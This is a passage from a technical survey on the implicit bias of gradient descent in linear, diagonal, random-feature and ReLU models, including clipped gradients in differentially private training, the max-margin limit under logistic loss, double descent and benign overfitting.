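| Starting scale α | Limit (θ₁, θ₂) | Euclidean norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.447 | 0.600 |
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.447 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.471 | 0.533 |
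| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.497 | 0.504 |
| → 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

All five rows describe runs that start with the same predictor, θ = 0, on the same data and end with zero loss. Only the size of the hidden weights u and v differs.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderately large α guarantees a nearly minimal Euclidean norm, but their guarantee for the ℓ1 norm requires an exponentially small α. Suppose there are 100 coefficients, and the smallest Euclidean norm of any interpolator is 2 and the smallest ℓ1 norm is 10. Then α = 10 is enough to come within 10% of the smallest squared Euclidean norm, but guaranteeing an ℓ1 norm within 10% of the smallest requires α below e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, under their theorem. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the table α = 0.01 already comes within 1%. They suggest that this requirement may explain why experimenters find the sparse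 limit hard to demonstrate in related models.

The choice between the extremes can decide whether the model learns anything useful. Woodworth and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs and a true coefficient vector β with only r of its d entries non-zero. The interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm predicts well with on the order of r log d samples, whereas the minimum-norm interpolator needs on the order of d. In this problem, a private method compared with the minimum-norm interpolator would look good merely because the reference is poor.

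The balance between layers matters as well as their overall scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies diagonal networks whose two layers start at different sizes, and measures the imbalance with a number s between −1 and 1. The regime depends on α/(1 − s²), so a very unbalanced start can keep the flow near the Euclidean solution even when α is small. In that paper's experiments with sparse true coefficients, balanced starts gave the lowest test error. Noise from random batches also affects which interpolator a diagonal network reaches, unlike in ordinary linear regression.

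### When fully connected linear networks reach the minimum norm

Depth alone does not produce sparsity. In a fully connected linear network, every input feeds every hidden unit, and the predictor is still linear in x. With two layers and a single output, its coefficients are θ = Uw, where U is the matrix of first-layer weights and w is the vector of output weights.

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, split U into a part U₁ in the span of the training inputs and a part U₂ in the unseen directions. The gradient never changes U₂, but θ can still change in the unseen directions because its component there is U₂w and the output weights w change.

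This happens, for example, in a network with one hidden unit. Take a single sample with input (1, 0) and label 1, and the predictor w(ax₁ + cx₂). Start at a = 1, c = 1 and w = 0, so that θ = (wa, wc) starts at zero. The second input is zero in the sample, so c stays at 1. Gradient flow conserves a² − w², which equals 1 at the start, and it stops when aw = 1. These two equations give a ≈ 1.272 and w ≈ 0.786, so the coefficients end at (1, 0.786) instead of the minimum-norm solution (1, 0). Linear regression started at the same predictor would leave the second coefficient at zero.

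Min and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the unseen part satisfy both U₂w = 0 and U₂U₁ᵀ = 0 at the start. If both hold and the flow reaches zero loss, it ends exactly at the minimum-norm interpolator. The example satisfies the first condition but not the second, since c times a is 1. All-zero weights satisfy both but never move. The simplest workable choice is to start every first-layer weight vector inside the span of the training inputs, which requires looking at the data first.

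If the hidden layer is wide, random initial weights chosen independently of the data approximately satisfy the conditions. With h hidden units and independent Gaussian initial weights of variance 1/h, products such as U₂U₁ᵀ are small because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Min and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large h, the distance to the minimum-norm solution is with high probability at most a constant times 1/√h. The constant grows exponentially with a quantity that depends on the data.

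Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) prove in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* that fully connected linear networks of any depth also approach the interpolator with minimum Euclidean norm as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero, provided that training reaches zero loss. In diagonal networks, small initial weights instead favour interpolators with a small ℓ1 norm.

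They tested this by training two-layer fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks on the sample with features (1, 2) and label 1, using the same initial coefficients and three starting scales. The theoretical limits for small scales are (0.2, 0.4) for the fully connected network, (0, 0.5) for the diagonal one and about (0.33, 0.33) for the convolutional one. Gradient descent ended where the theory predicted, and the initial direction mattered less at small scales.

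### Which bias predicts best

Different parameterisations favour different norms, so the Euclidean norm needs a justification beyond convenience. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, consider interpolators that minimise a potential, defined as a sum of convex functions, one for each coefficient. This class includes both the Euclidean and the ℓ1 norm, and they ask which potential gives the lowest error on new data.

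Their analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, Gaussian label noise with variance σ², and true coefficients drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The numbers of samples and parameters both go to infinity at a fixed ratio κ = n/p below 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, scaled so that an input vector has length about 1, every interpolator in the class has an expected loss of at least

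σ²/(1 − κ) + (1 − κ)/I.

Here I is the Fisher information of the distribution of the coefficients, which measures how sharply its density varies and equals 1 for a Gaussian with variance 1. The first term is the error from fitting noisy labels exactly, and the second reflects how much of β the samples leave undetermined. As κ approaches 1, the first term grows and the second shrinks.

The minimum-norm interpolator attains this bound when the true coefficients are Gaussian. With Gaussian coefficients and inputs of unequal variance, it is still optimal if the labels have no noise. With noisy labels, the best potential puts a larger penalty on coefficients of high-variance inputs, so finding it requires knowing those variances.

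For other coefficients, the best potential depends on the noise. Varma and Hassibi evaluated their formulas numerically for true coefficients of which 30% were non-zero. At σ = 0.3, the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator beat the minimum-Euclidean-norm interpolator for some values of κ. At σ = 0.7, the ℓ1 interpolator did much worse, and the Euclidean one came close to the bound. The best potential in this problem looks like a smoothed ℓ1 norm that becomes more quadratic as the noise grows. The hyperbolic entropy has a similar shape at intermediate starting scales, since it is quadratic near zero and almost linear far from it.

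These results make the minimum-norm interpolator a reasonable reference when the labels are noisy or nothing suggests that the true coefficients are sparse. However, it is compared only with other interpolators. With Gaussian coefficients of variance 1, κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, the best possible loss in the class is 1.48, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.49.

The theory also does not settle the matter for deep networks. Varma and Hassibi cite experiments by Azizan and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 11 million weights, using mirror descent with several potentials. A potential based on the ℓ10 norm, which discourages large individual weights, gave better test accuracy than ordinary SGD, and one based on the ℓ1 norm gave lower accuracy.

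### ReLU networks on high-dimensional data

The networks analysed so far in this section are mostly linear in x. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* studies a single trained neuron, f(x) = max(wᵀx, 0), and the difference of two such neurons. The inputs are random, but training changes the weights inside the nonlinearity, so this is not a random-feature model. A sample affects a neuron's gradient only while the neuron is active on that sample (wᵀx > 0).

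The theorems assume that the inputs have mean zero and, after a rotation and rescaling, independent coordinates without heavy tails. If all input coordinates have variance 1, the dimension d must exceed a large constant times n², so that any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. The labels can take any values whose sizes lie between two positive bounds. Training must start from small weights in the span of the inputs, with every sample active, and use a step size of order 1/d.

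Under these conditions, samples with positive labels stay active in the single neuron, while those with negative labels soon become and stay inactive. From then on, training is linear regression on the samples with positive labels. The neuron fits the positive labels and outputs zero for the negative ones, which is the best possible fit because its output is never negative. In the two-neuron model, one neuron fits the positive labels and the other fits the negative ones, so the model fits all the labels.

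The limit is close to the minimum-norm solution for the same network but generally not equal to it. For a single neuron with n₋ negative labels, the paper proves upper and lower bounds of order √(n₋/d) on the distance between the two solutions. They differ because the first step adds contributions from the negative samples, and later steps cannot remove them once those samples are inactive. If all the labels are positive, the two solutions coincide.

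"Close" here refers to absolute distance. With nearly perpendicular inputs and n₊ positive labels, the minimum-norm weight vector has length of order √(n₊/d). When positive and negative labels are about equally common, the gap is therefore comparable to the length of the solution, and both shrink together as the dimension grows.

If a sample with a positive label is inactive at initialisation, as can happen with random weights, it may stay inactive, in which case the neuron never fits it. The paper also cites a 2021 counterexample by Vardi and Shamir, with three samples in three dimensions, which rules out a general description of the implicit bias for data without the assumed high-dimensional structure, even for one ReLU neuron.

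"The gradient-flow solution" therefore identifies a reference only when the writer specifies the starting point and the parameterisation, including the scale of the initial weights when the parameters are multiplied together. Bombari and Mondelli specify both. If the private run instead started at a random θ₀ while the reference started at zero, the comparison would attribute the effect of (I − P)θ₀ to privacy.

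## Other losses, clipped gradients and labels that cannot all be fitted

DP-GD clips each sample's gradient, so even without noise it does not follow the gradient of the squared loss. Whether θ* is still its natural end point depends on how much the limit of training changes with the loss. In linear and random-feature models that can fit every label, many losses lead to the same limit. This no longer holds when the loss has no finite minimum, as with the logistic loss, or when labels conflict.

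### Losses that share one limit

Gunasekar and colleagues consider losses with a unique finite root. Such a loss ℓ(ŷ, y) compares a prediction ŷ with a label y, and it approaches its minimum of zero exactly when ŷ approaches y. The squared loss has this property. So does the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold B and linear beyond it. With r = ŷ − y, and scaled to match the squared loss r², it is

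h(r) = r² if |r| ≤ B, and 2B|r| − B² if |r| > B.

Statisticians use the Huber loss because its slope never exceeds 2B, which limits the influence of a single very wrong label. Multiplying a sample's loss by a positive weight also preserves the unique finite root.

Their theorem assumes that the model can fit every label and that gradient flow from θ₀ converges to a point with zero loss. Then, for every loss with a unique finite root, that point is the interpolator nearest to θ₀, which is Φ⁺Y + (I − P)θ₀.

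For the proof, write the gradient of the training loss as

(1/n) Σ ℓ′(φ(xᵢ)ᵀθ, yᵢ) φ(xᵢ),

where ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ with respect to the prediction. The choice of loss affects only the numbers that multiply the feature vectors, so by the earlier span argument the flow can reach no interpolator except the nearest one. A point with zero loss is an interpolator because the root is unique, so the flow must end there. Nothing in this argument requires all samples to have the same loss.

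The flow's path and speed depend on the loss. The table gives (θ₁, θ₂) for three versions of the flow started from zero, using the earlier three-parameter example with features (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and labels 3 and 1. θ₃ stays at 0 in all three.

| Time t | Squared loss | Second sample weighted 9 times | Each sample's gradient clipped to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.989, 0.393) | (0.989, 0.989) | (0.250, 0.250) |
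| 1 | (1.000, 0.632) | (1.000, 1.000) | (0.500, 0.500) |
| 2 | (1.000, 0.865) | (1.000, 1.000) | (0.980, 0.816) |
| 5 | (1.000, 0.993) | (1.000, 1.000) | (1.000, 0.991) |
| ∞ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Gradient flow converges much more slowly on some losses than on the squared loss. For a single sample with one feature of size 1 and an initial error of 1, gradient flow on the squared loss cuts the error to 1% by t ≈ 2.3. The loss r⁴ is also minimised at zero error, but it is so flat near zero that the error shrinks as 1/√(1 + 8t) and doesn't reach 1% until t ≈ 1,250.

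### Proving that the flow reaches zero loss

The theorem assumes that the flow reaches zero loss, which a unique finite root does not guarantee. Gunasekar and colleagues mention the truncated squared loss, which stops growing once the error passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a sample with label 3 and prediction 0 lies on the flat part, where the slope is zero, so gradient flow that starts there never moves.

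Li and colleagues replace the assumption with a proof, using a 2004 theorem by Alvarez, Bolte and Brahic. For gradient flow on θ itself, their result shows that the flow converges to a minimiser if the training loss is convex, has a minimiser, and has a locally Lipschitz gradient, which means that within any bounded region the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. When the model can fit every label, the minimisers of a loss with a unique finite root are exactly the interpolators, so the flow ends at the one nearest its starting point.

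A short calculation shows why convexity helps. Let θ̂ be any interpolator, so that L(θ̂) = 0. Convexity gives

d/dt ½‖θ − θ̂‖² = −∇L(θ)ᵀ(θ − θ̂) ≤ −L(θ).

As long as the loss is positive, the flow gets closer to every interpolator at once. It cannot do so forever at a fixed rate, because distances cannot become negative. Since the loss never increases along the flow, adding up the inequality over time gives

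L(θ(t)) ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖² / (2t),

which goes to zero.

The squared and Huber losses meet these conditions. The absolute loss |r| is convex with a unique finite root, but its slope jumps at zero, so the smoothness condition excludes it. Li and colleagues also treat quasi-convex losses, for which the parameters with loss below any given level form a convex set. Such a loss can be flat in places away from its minimum, and in general Li and colleagues prove only that the flow converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

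The same reasoning applies to the diagonal linear networks of the previous section. Their potential R depends on the starting weights and the parameterisation but not on the loss, so gradient flow still gives the interpolator with the smallest R when a Huber loss replaces the squared loss.

### Clipping as a change of loss

In *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020), Song, Steinke and colleagues proved that clipping each sample's gradient is equivalent to training on a different convex loss. Their proof covers any convex loss that depends on θ only through φ(x)ᵀθ, which includes linear and random-feature regression.

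With the squared loss, sample i has the gradient 2rφ(xᵢ), where r is its current error. Clipping turns it into

φ(xᵢ) · 2r · min(1, C / (2|r| ‖φ(xᵢ)‖)).

For small errors, the number multiplying φ(xᵢ) is 2r. For large ones it is C/‖φ(xᵢ)‖ with the sign of r. This is the slope of a Huber loss with its own threshold for each sample,

Bᵢ = C / (2‖φ(xᵢ)‖).

*Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives the same correspondence for half the squared loss, so its threshold has no factor of 2. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (2025) contains a similar derivation for training with one sample per step. In each case, samples with longer feature vectors have lower thresholds, so clipping affects them at smaller errors.

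For other convex losses, Song and colleagues use the fact that the slope of a convex function of one variable never decreases from left to right. Capping the slope above and below keeps it non-decreasing, so the capped slope is the slope of another convex function.

Each clipped squared loss is convex, has a continuous slope and is zero only when the error is zero. If the model can fit every label, the clipped flow therefore reaches zero loss and, by the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, ends at the interpolator nearest to its start. If it starts from zero, that interpolator is θ* = Φ⁺Y, however small C is. This conclusion follows from the two papers together, but neither proves it.

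Leaving noise aside, clipping then matters only because DP-GD stops at a finite time. The average of the clipped gradients has norm at most C, so the flow needs a time of at least ‖θ*‖/C to get from zero to θ*. In the table, with C = 1, that minimum is √2 ≈ 1.41. At t = 1 the clipped flow has reached only (0.5, 0.5), whereas the unclipped flow has already fitted the first sample almost perfectly. A very small C can therefore leave a private run far short of θ*, which is one reason Bombari and Mondelli derive C from a bound on where the private path can go.

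Non-private training often clips the averaged gradient instead of each sample's gradient. This changes only the speed of gradient flow, because the direction of movement at each point stays the same. It is much less useful for privacy, since replacing one sample could shift the clipped average by up to 2C, compared with 2C/n under per-sample clipping.

The equivalence with a convex loss depends on having a single output, because a sample's gradient then always points along φ(xᵢ) and clipping changes only the scalar that multiplies it. In a classifier with three or more classes, each class has its own parameter vector, and the relative sizes of their gradients change during training. Song and colleagues prove that for the usual multi-class logistic loss, the clipped gradients need not be the gradient of any reasonable function. Clipping each class's gradient separately does not solve the problem.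 They also extend the negative result to neural networks with common activation functions, so the deduction above does not carry over to fully trained networks.

### Logistic loss: a direction instead of a limit

Classification often uses labels of +1 and −1, with the sign of φ(x)ᵀθ as the predicted class. The standard training loss is the logistic loss,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀθ)).

The logistic loss falls as correct predictions grow in magnitude but never reaches zero. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some θ classifies every training sample correctly. This always holds when the training feature vectors are linearly independent, because the model can then fit the labels ±1 exactly. Scaling up such a θ brings the loss as close to zero as desired, so no finite θ minimises it. Gradient flow drives the loss to zero, so the length of θ(t) grows without bound.

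The exponential loss e^(−yφ(x)ᵀθ) is almost identical to the logistic loss for large correct predictions, and its gradient flow is easier to solve. With one sample, one feature of size 1 and label +1, the flow is dθ/dt = e^(−θ). The solution starting from θ(0) = 0 is θ(t) = ln(1 + t), so the loss is 1/(1 + t).

Although θ(t) has no limit, its direction does. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the solution of

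minimise ‖θ‖ subject to yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀθ ≥ 1 for every i.

Vardi states the result for gradient flow. The solution is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary through the origin that separates the two classes with the largest distance to the closest training feature vector. The hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method, computes it directly.

The maximum margin appears because each sample's gradient shrinks exponentially as its prediction grows. Once θ is large, the samples with the smallest values of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀθ, known as support vectors, dominate the gradient. The direction of θ then approaches a positive combination of the terms yᵢφ(xᵢ) from those samples, which is the optimality condition of the margin problem. The starting point and early steps do not affect the final direction, because their contribution to θ is bounded while θ grows indefinitely. With the squared loss, however,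 the part of θ₀ in the unseen directions remains in the limit.

The two losses can produce classifiers that disagree. Take two samples with features (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), both labelled +1. The minimum-norm interpolator must predict exactly 1 for both, so it is (1, −1, 0). The maximum-margin vector is (1, 0, 0), which predicts 1 and 2, so only the first sample is a support vector. A new input with features (1, 2, 0) gets the prediction −1 from the interpolator and +1 from the maximum-margin vector. If every sample is a support vector, all the margin constraints hold with equality, so the maximum-margin vector is the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels.

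Convergence in direction is slow. If the loss is exponential and θ starts at zero, the second parameter in this example approaches (ln 4)/3 ≈ 0.46, while the first grows roughly like ln t. At t = 1,000 the loss is about 0.001, and θ(t) is 4.2 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. At t = 1,000,000 the loss is a thousand times smaller, but the angle is still 2.0 degrees.

The general rates follow the same pattern. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that, on separable data, gradient descent reduces the loss at a rate of 1/t, the component of θ along the maximum-margin direction grows like log t, and the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t. These rates hold for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss repeatedly rises and falls.

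Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction gradient descent converges to depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss falls for large correct predictions. It converges to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the prediction, but can converge to a different direction when the tails are heavier. For linear models with the exponential loss, they also improved the convergence rate to log(t)/√t by enlarging the steps as the gradients vanish.

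Other training methods can maximise a different margin. Steepest descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest relative to a chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, with the exponential loss, steepest descent maximises the margin in that norm. AdaGrad is an exception, since its final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

In practice, training stops at a finite loss, when the starting point may still matter. Vardi describes an analysis of deep diagonal networks trained until the loss reaches a fixed value, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the initial weights are large relative to that accuracy, the solution is close to the one that maximises the Euclidean margin, although the infinite-time theory predicts a sparser one. The theory is also weaker for nonlinear networks. A network is homogeneous if scaling all its weights by a factor scales its output by a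 fixed power of that factor. In such networks, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a margin problem, but that point need not have the largest margin.

Excess population risk is measured against the expected loss of a particular reference, so the absence of a limit is a serious problem. Suppose the maximum-margin direction misclassifies new inputs with positive probability. As θ(t) grows, the logistic loss on those inputs grows without bound, so the flow's population risk tends to infinity even as its training loss tends to zero. A private model with finite parameters would then have an excess risk of minus infinity, which does not measure how much privacy increases the risk. Soudry and colleagues likewise point out that held-out loss may increase while further training still improves the classifier.

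Researchers studying private classification can compare error rates instead, since the predicted classes depend only on the direction of θ. They can also keep the logistic loss and use gradient flow stopped at a stated time as the reference. Bombari and Mondelli avoid the problem by using the squared loss, for which θ* is finite.

### Conflicting labels

The theorem on unique finite roots does not apply when samples with identical features have different labels, because the minimum loss is then above zero. This can happen in medical records, where two patients may have the same recorded measurements but different outcomes.

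The simplest case has one parameter and a single input with feature 1, which appears three times with labels 0, 0 and 3. Every prediction is θ, and the limit depends on the loss:

| Loss | Limit of θ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | The mean of the labels |
| Absolute | 0 | The median of the labels |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 0.5 | The slopes 2θ + 2θ − 2 add up to zero |

With the squared loss, the third sample's loss has a slope of −4 at θ = 1, which balances the slopes of 2 from each of the other two. The Huber loss caps the third sample's slope at −2, so the limit moves to θ = 0.5. Reweighting also moves the limit. With the squared loss, counting the third sample four times gives θ = 2.

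Because the feature has length 1, a Huber threshold of 1 corresponds to clipping at C = 2. Clipped gradient flow on this example ends at C/4 for any C up to 4, and at 1 for larger values. The longest sample gradient at θ = 1 has length 4, so clipping has no effect there once C reaches 4. In general, if no sample gradient is longer than C at a minimiser of the original loss, the clipped gradients still sum to zero there, so that point also minimises the clipped loss. At an interpolator every sample's gradient is zero, so any positive C is large enough. Clipping therefore leaves the limit unchanged when the model can fit the data, but can shift it when labels conflict.

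The shift can greatly reduce accuracy. Song and colleagues construct a logistic regression problem in which every per-sample gradient has norm at most 1. Clipping at any C below ¼ leaves an excess training loss that does not vanish as the number of samples n grows, whereas DP-GD without such clipping has an excess loss of order 1/n.

A shifted limit can be better, however. If the label 3 is a recording error, 0.5 is a better estimate than 1. *Adapting to noise tails in private linear regression* (2026) uses the Huber loss to limit the effect of extreme label noise. In its analysis of problems with few parameters, the non-private benchmark is the minimiser of the Huber loss on the same data. The analysis requires noisy clipped gradient descent to start near this minimiser, because the Huber loss curves only where errors are below the threshold.

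When labels conflict, a reference therefore has to specify the loss as well as the starting point. If a private run with C = 2 ends near 0.5 in the three-label example, it is about 0.5 away from the squared-loss limit of 1, and that gap would remain even with no noise and unlimited training. The squared-loss limit is an appropriate reference for measuring the total effect of switching to DP-GD, but isolating the effect of noise and early stopping requires the limit of the clipped loss, 0.5. Song and colleagues use the minimum of the clipped loss as the reference when they bound the excess training loss. Their bound grows with the square root of the rank of the feature matrix, which is at most n, and does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters p.

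## How well the limit predicts new data, and when stopping earlier does better

How useful θ* is as a reference depends on its error on new data, which theorists can calculate almost exactly for linear and random-feature models. The error ranges from nearly the lowest possible to far worse than always predicting zero, depending on the ratio of p to n, the spread of the features, the noise in the labels and the target function.

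### Bias and variance of the interpolator

Suppose the labels follow Y = Φβ + ξ, where the entries of ξ are independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let P = Φ⁺Φ again be the projection onto the span of the training feature vectors. Then θ* = Φ⁺Y = Pβ + Φ⁺ξ, which differs from the true coefficients by

θ* − β = −(I − P)β + Φ⁺ξ.

On a new input, the prediction is off by φ(x)ᵀ(θ* − β). Squaring this and averaging over the label noise and over new inputs gives

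βᵀ(I − P)S(I − P)β + σ² tr(SΦ⁺(Φ⁺)ᵀ),

where S is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over new inputs and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with β is the bias. It comes from the part of β in the unseen directions, which training from zero leaves at zero. The term with σ² is the variance, the damage done by fitting the noise. The population risk also includes the noise in the new label itself, which no model can predict.

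If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the variance equals σ² times the sum of 1/λ over the positive eigenvalues λ of the kernel matrix K, so one tiny eigenvalue can make it very large. In the earlier example with two nearly identical samples, K had an eigenvalue of 0.005, and a difference of 1 between the two labels produced a coefficient of −10.

### The peak at p = n

Such tiny eigenvalues are typical when p is close to n, because a random square matrix is usually almost singular. With p well above n, the training feature vectors are longer and closer to perpendicular, so the smallest eigenvalue grows. With p well below n, many samples constrain each parameter and much of the noise averages out. The variance is therefore largest at p = n.

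For uncorrelated Gaussian features and large n and p, the average error is

- σ² p/(n − p) when p < n;
- (1 − n/p)‖β‖² + σ² n/(p − n) when p > n.

As p increases, the error typically falls at first in models where extra features help to represent the target. It then rises to a peak at p = n and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Belkin and colleagues described it in general terms in 2019 and demonstrated it in random forests, random-feature models and neural networks.

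Linear regression reproduces the peak but not the benefit of a very large model. In the formula for p > n, as p grows, the variance falls towards zero and the bias rises towards ‖β‖², the error of always predicting zero. With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the lowest error beyond the peak is 0.91, at p ≈ 3.4n, compared with 0.06 for a model with p = n/10 and the same total signal. Part of the reason is that p is also the input dimension here, so increasing it makes the problem harder as well as the model larger.

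With random features, the model size p can vary independently of the data dimension d. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) gives the exact error in the limit where n, p and d grow in fixed proportion, with inputs and first-layer weights uniformly distributed on a sphere. The table shows the error from these formulas for a linear target of strength 1, noise variance 0.5, ReLU features and n = 3d, alongside the error of linear regression with the same signal and noise.

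| p/n | Linear: bias | Linear: variance | Linear: total | Random features: bias | Random features: variance | Random features: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 5.00 | 5.09 | 1.48 | 5.16 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| → ∞ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

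In the random-feature model, bias and variance both diverge at p = n and fall steadily as p grows beyond it. The test error therefore peaks at p = n even when the labels contain no noise. A finite number of random features cannot represent a linear function exactly, and near p = n the part they miss increases the error in the same way as noise. Mei and Montanari found excellent agreement between the formulas and simulations with noise-free labels and n = 3d, averaged over 20 runs.

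They keep a small penalty on the length of θ while the dimensions grow and remove it only afterwards. They conjecture that the result equals the error of the exact minimum-norm interpolator, but they do not prove that the two limits can be exchanged, which is the one gap in their proof.

At p = 1.1n, the error of θ* in this example is more than six times that of predicting zero. Almost any method that avoids fitting the labels exactly would look good by comparison, including DP-GD, whose error has no such peak.

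### Why the nonlinearity acts as a penalty

The low error at large p has a simple explanation in terms of the kernel. When p is much larger than n, the inner product of two feature vectors, divided by p, is close to a fixed function h(u) of u = xᵀx′/d. Two different random inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so u is only about 1/√d and h(u) is close to its linear approximation h(0) + h′(0)u. For an input paired with itself, u = 1 and the higher-order terms count in full. Apart from a constant that does not affect the limiting error, this gives

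K/p ≈ h′(0) XXᵀ/d + [h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)] I,

where X is the matrix of training inputs. The nonlinear part of the kernel survives only as an addition to the diagonal.

Ridge regression adds the same kind of term, because its penalty on the squared length of the coefficients appears as a constant on the diagonal of the kernel matrix. On new inputs, the random-feature interpolator therefore predicts like linear ridge regression with a penalty of

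b = [h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)] / h′(0),

although nobody added a penalty to the loss. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. For ReLU features, b ≈ 0.36.

The interpolator still fits every training label. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, describe it as the sum of a smooth linear function that captures the signal and a function made of narrow spikes at the training inputs. The spikes absorb the remaining errors and have almost no effect on a typical new input.

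For a linear target, the best total penalty equals the ratio of noise to signal, so adding an explicit penalty improves on the interpolator only if that ratio is larger than the self-induced penalty b. If the ratio is smaller, the self-induced penalty is already too strong, and any addition makes the predictions worse. For very wide models, Mei and Montanari prove that such a threshold exists, and their formula for the critical signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to 1/b, or about 2.75 for ReLU. The example in the table has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, so a penalty helps, but it lowers the error only from 0.189 to 0.186.

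### Plateaus between powers of d

The linear approximation also limits what the interpolator can learn. When n and p are proportional to d, random features learn only the linear part of the target. The nonlinear part behaves like extra label noise, and the test error cannot fall below the variance of that nonlinear part. Mei and Montanari illustrated this with d = 100, n = 300 and three problems with the same linear part. One added noise of variance 0.5, and the other two added nonlinear terms of the same variance. The three test errors were nearly the same.

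Mei and Montanari cite a theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues for very wide random-feature models. If the number of samples n lies clearly between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, the model can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k. The error therefore falls in stages as n grows, staying on a plateau until n passes the next power of d. With unlimited samples, the same rule holds for the number of features p.

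This happens because a thousand samples are enough to estimate the linear coefficients of a polynomial in 100 variables but far too few for the quadratic ones. Such a polynomial has 100 linear terms, 5,050 quadratic terms and 171,700 cubic terms. The kernel spreads its weight evenly over the quadratic terms. On the training set, its quadratic part then acts like another constant on the diagonal and contributes only to the spikes.

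If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 and the inputs have variance 1, the product term contributes 0.5 of the total variance of 1.5. On the linear plateau, the limit misses that third however wide the model is. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues note that learning more from the same number of samples requires features that adapt during training or an architecture with built-in structure, such as the shared local weights of a convolutional network.

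Bombari and Mondelli's assumptions on n and p place their reference, θ*, on the linear plateau and far from the peak at p = n. If the plateau rule also holds for their inputs, θ* is close to the best linear predictor, and a small excess risk means the private model predicts almost as well as that predictor. For a strongly nonlinear target, both the private model and θ* could still predict poorly.

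### When fitting noisy labels does little harm

In the random-feature column of the table, fitting noise of variance 0.5 adds at least 0.16 to the error however large p is. Sometimes the added error vanishes as n grows, which researchers call benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found conditions for it in linear regression in 2020. Chatterji and Long restate the 2020 bounds in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2023).

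Let ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of S, which are the variances of the features along its eigendirections. Choose a number k of leading directions, and let s_k be the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Two effective ranks measure how evenly the variance is spread over the remaining directions:

r_k = s_k / ν_{k+1} and R_k = s_k² / (ν²_{k+1} + ν²_{k+2} + …).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if all of these have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few of them dominate. Take k as the smallest number for which r_k is at least a large constant times n. If n is also large enough compared with k and r₀, then with high probability, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

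bias ≤ (s_k/n) ‖β‖² and variance ≤ k/n + n/R_k.

Overfitting is benign if s_k/n, k/n and n/R_k all tend to zero. This requires a few directions to carry most of the variance and far more than n weak directions to share the rest fairly evenly. The model learns the signal along the strong directions and fits the noise with small coefficients spread over the weak ones. These small coefficients barely affect a new prediction.

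For example, suppose there are n = 1,000 samples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. With k = 10, the sum s_k is 10 and both effective ranks are 100,000, so all three ratios equal 0.01. If all the features had equal variance instead, k would be 0 and s_k/n would be the variance of one feature times p/n, so the bound on the bias would not vanish. The actual bias in that case approaches 1, as the linear columns of the table show.

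Chatterji and Long prove that a linear network of any depth, once gradient flow has fitted it to the labels, has the same variance as the minimum-norm interpolator. Depth and the starting weights change only the bias, and in their analysis a random start usually increases it. In simulations with three-layer linear networks and 100 samples, the error grew with the scale of the initial weights in the first or last layer. In three-layer ReLU networks with 500 samples, the effect was clear only for the first layer.

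### Stopping the flow at time t

DP-GD stops at a finite time, so its natural comparison is the same flow stopped early as well as its limit. Along an eigendirection v with positive eigenvalue λ, gradient flow from zero has covered the fraction 1 − e^(−2λt/n) of the distance to its limit by time t. Averaged over the label noise, the squared error of the coefficient along v is

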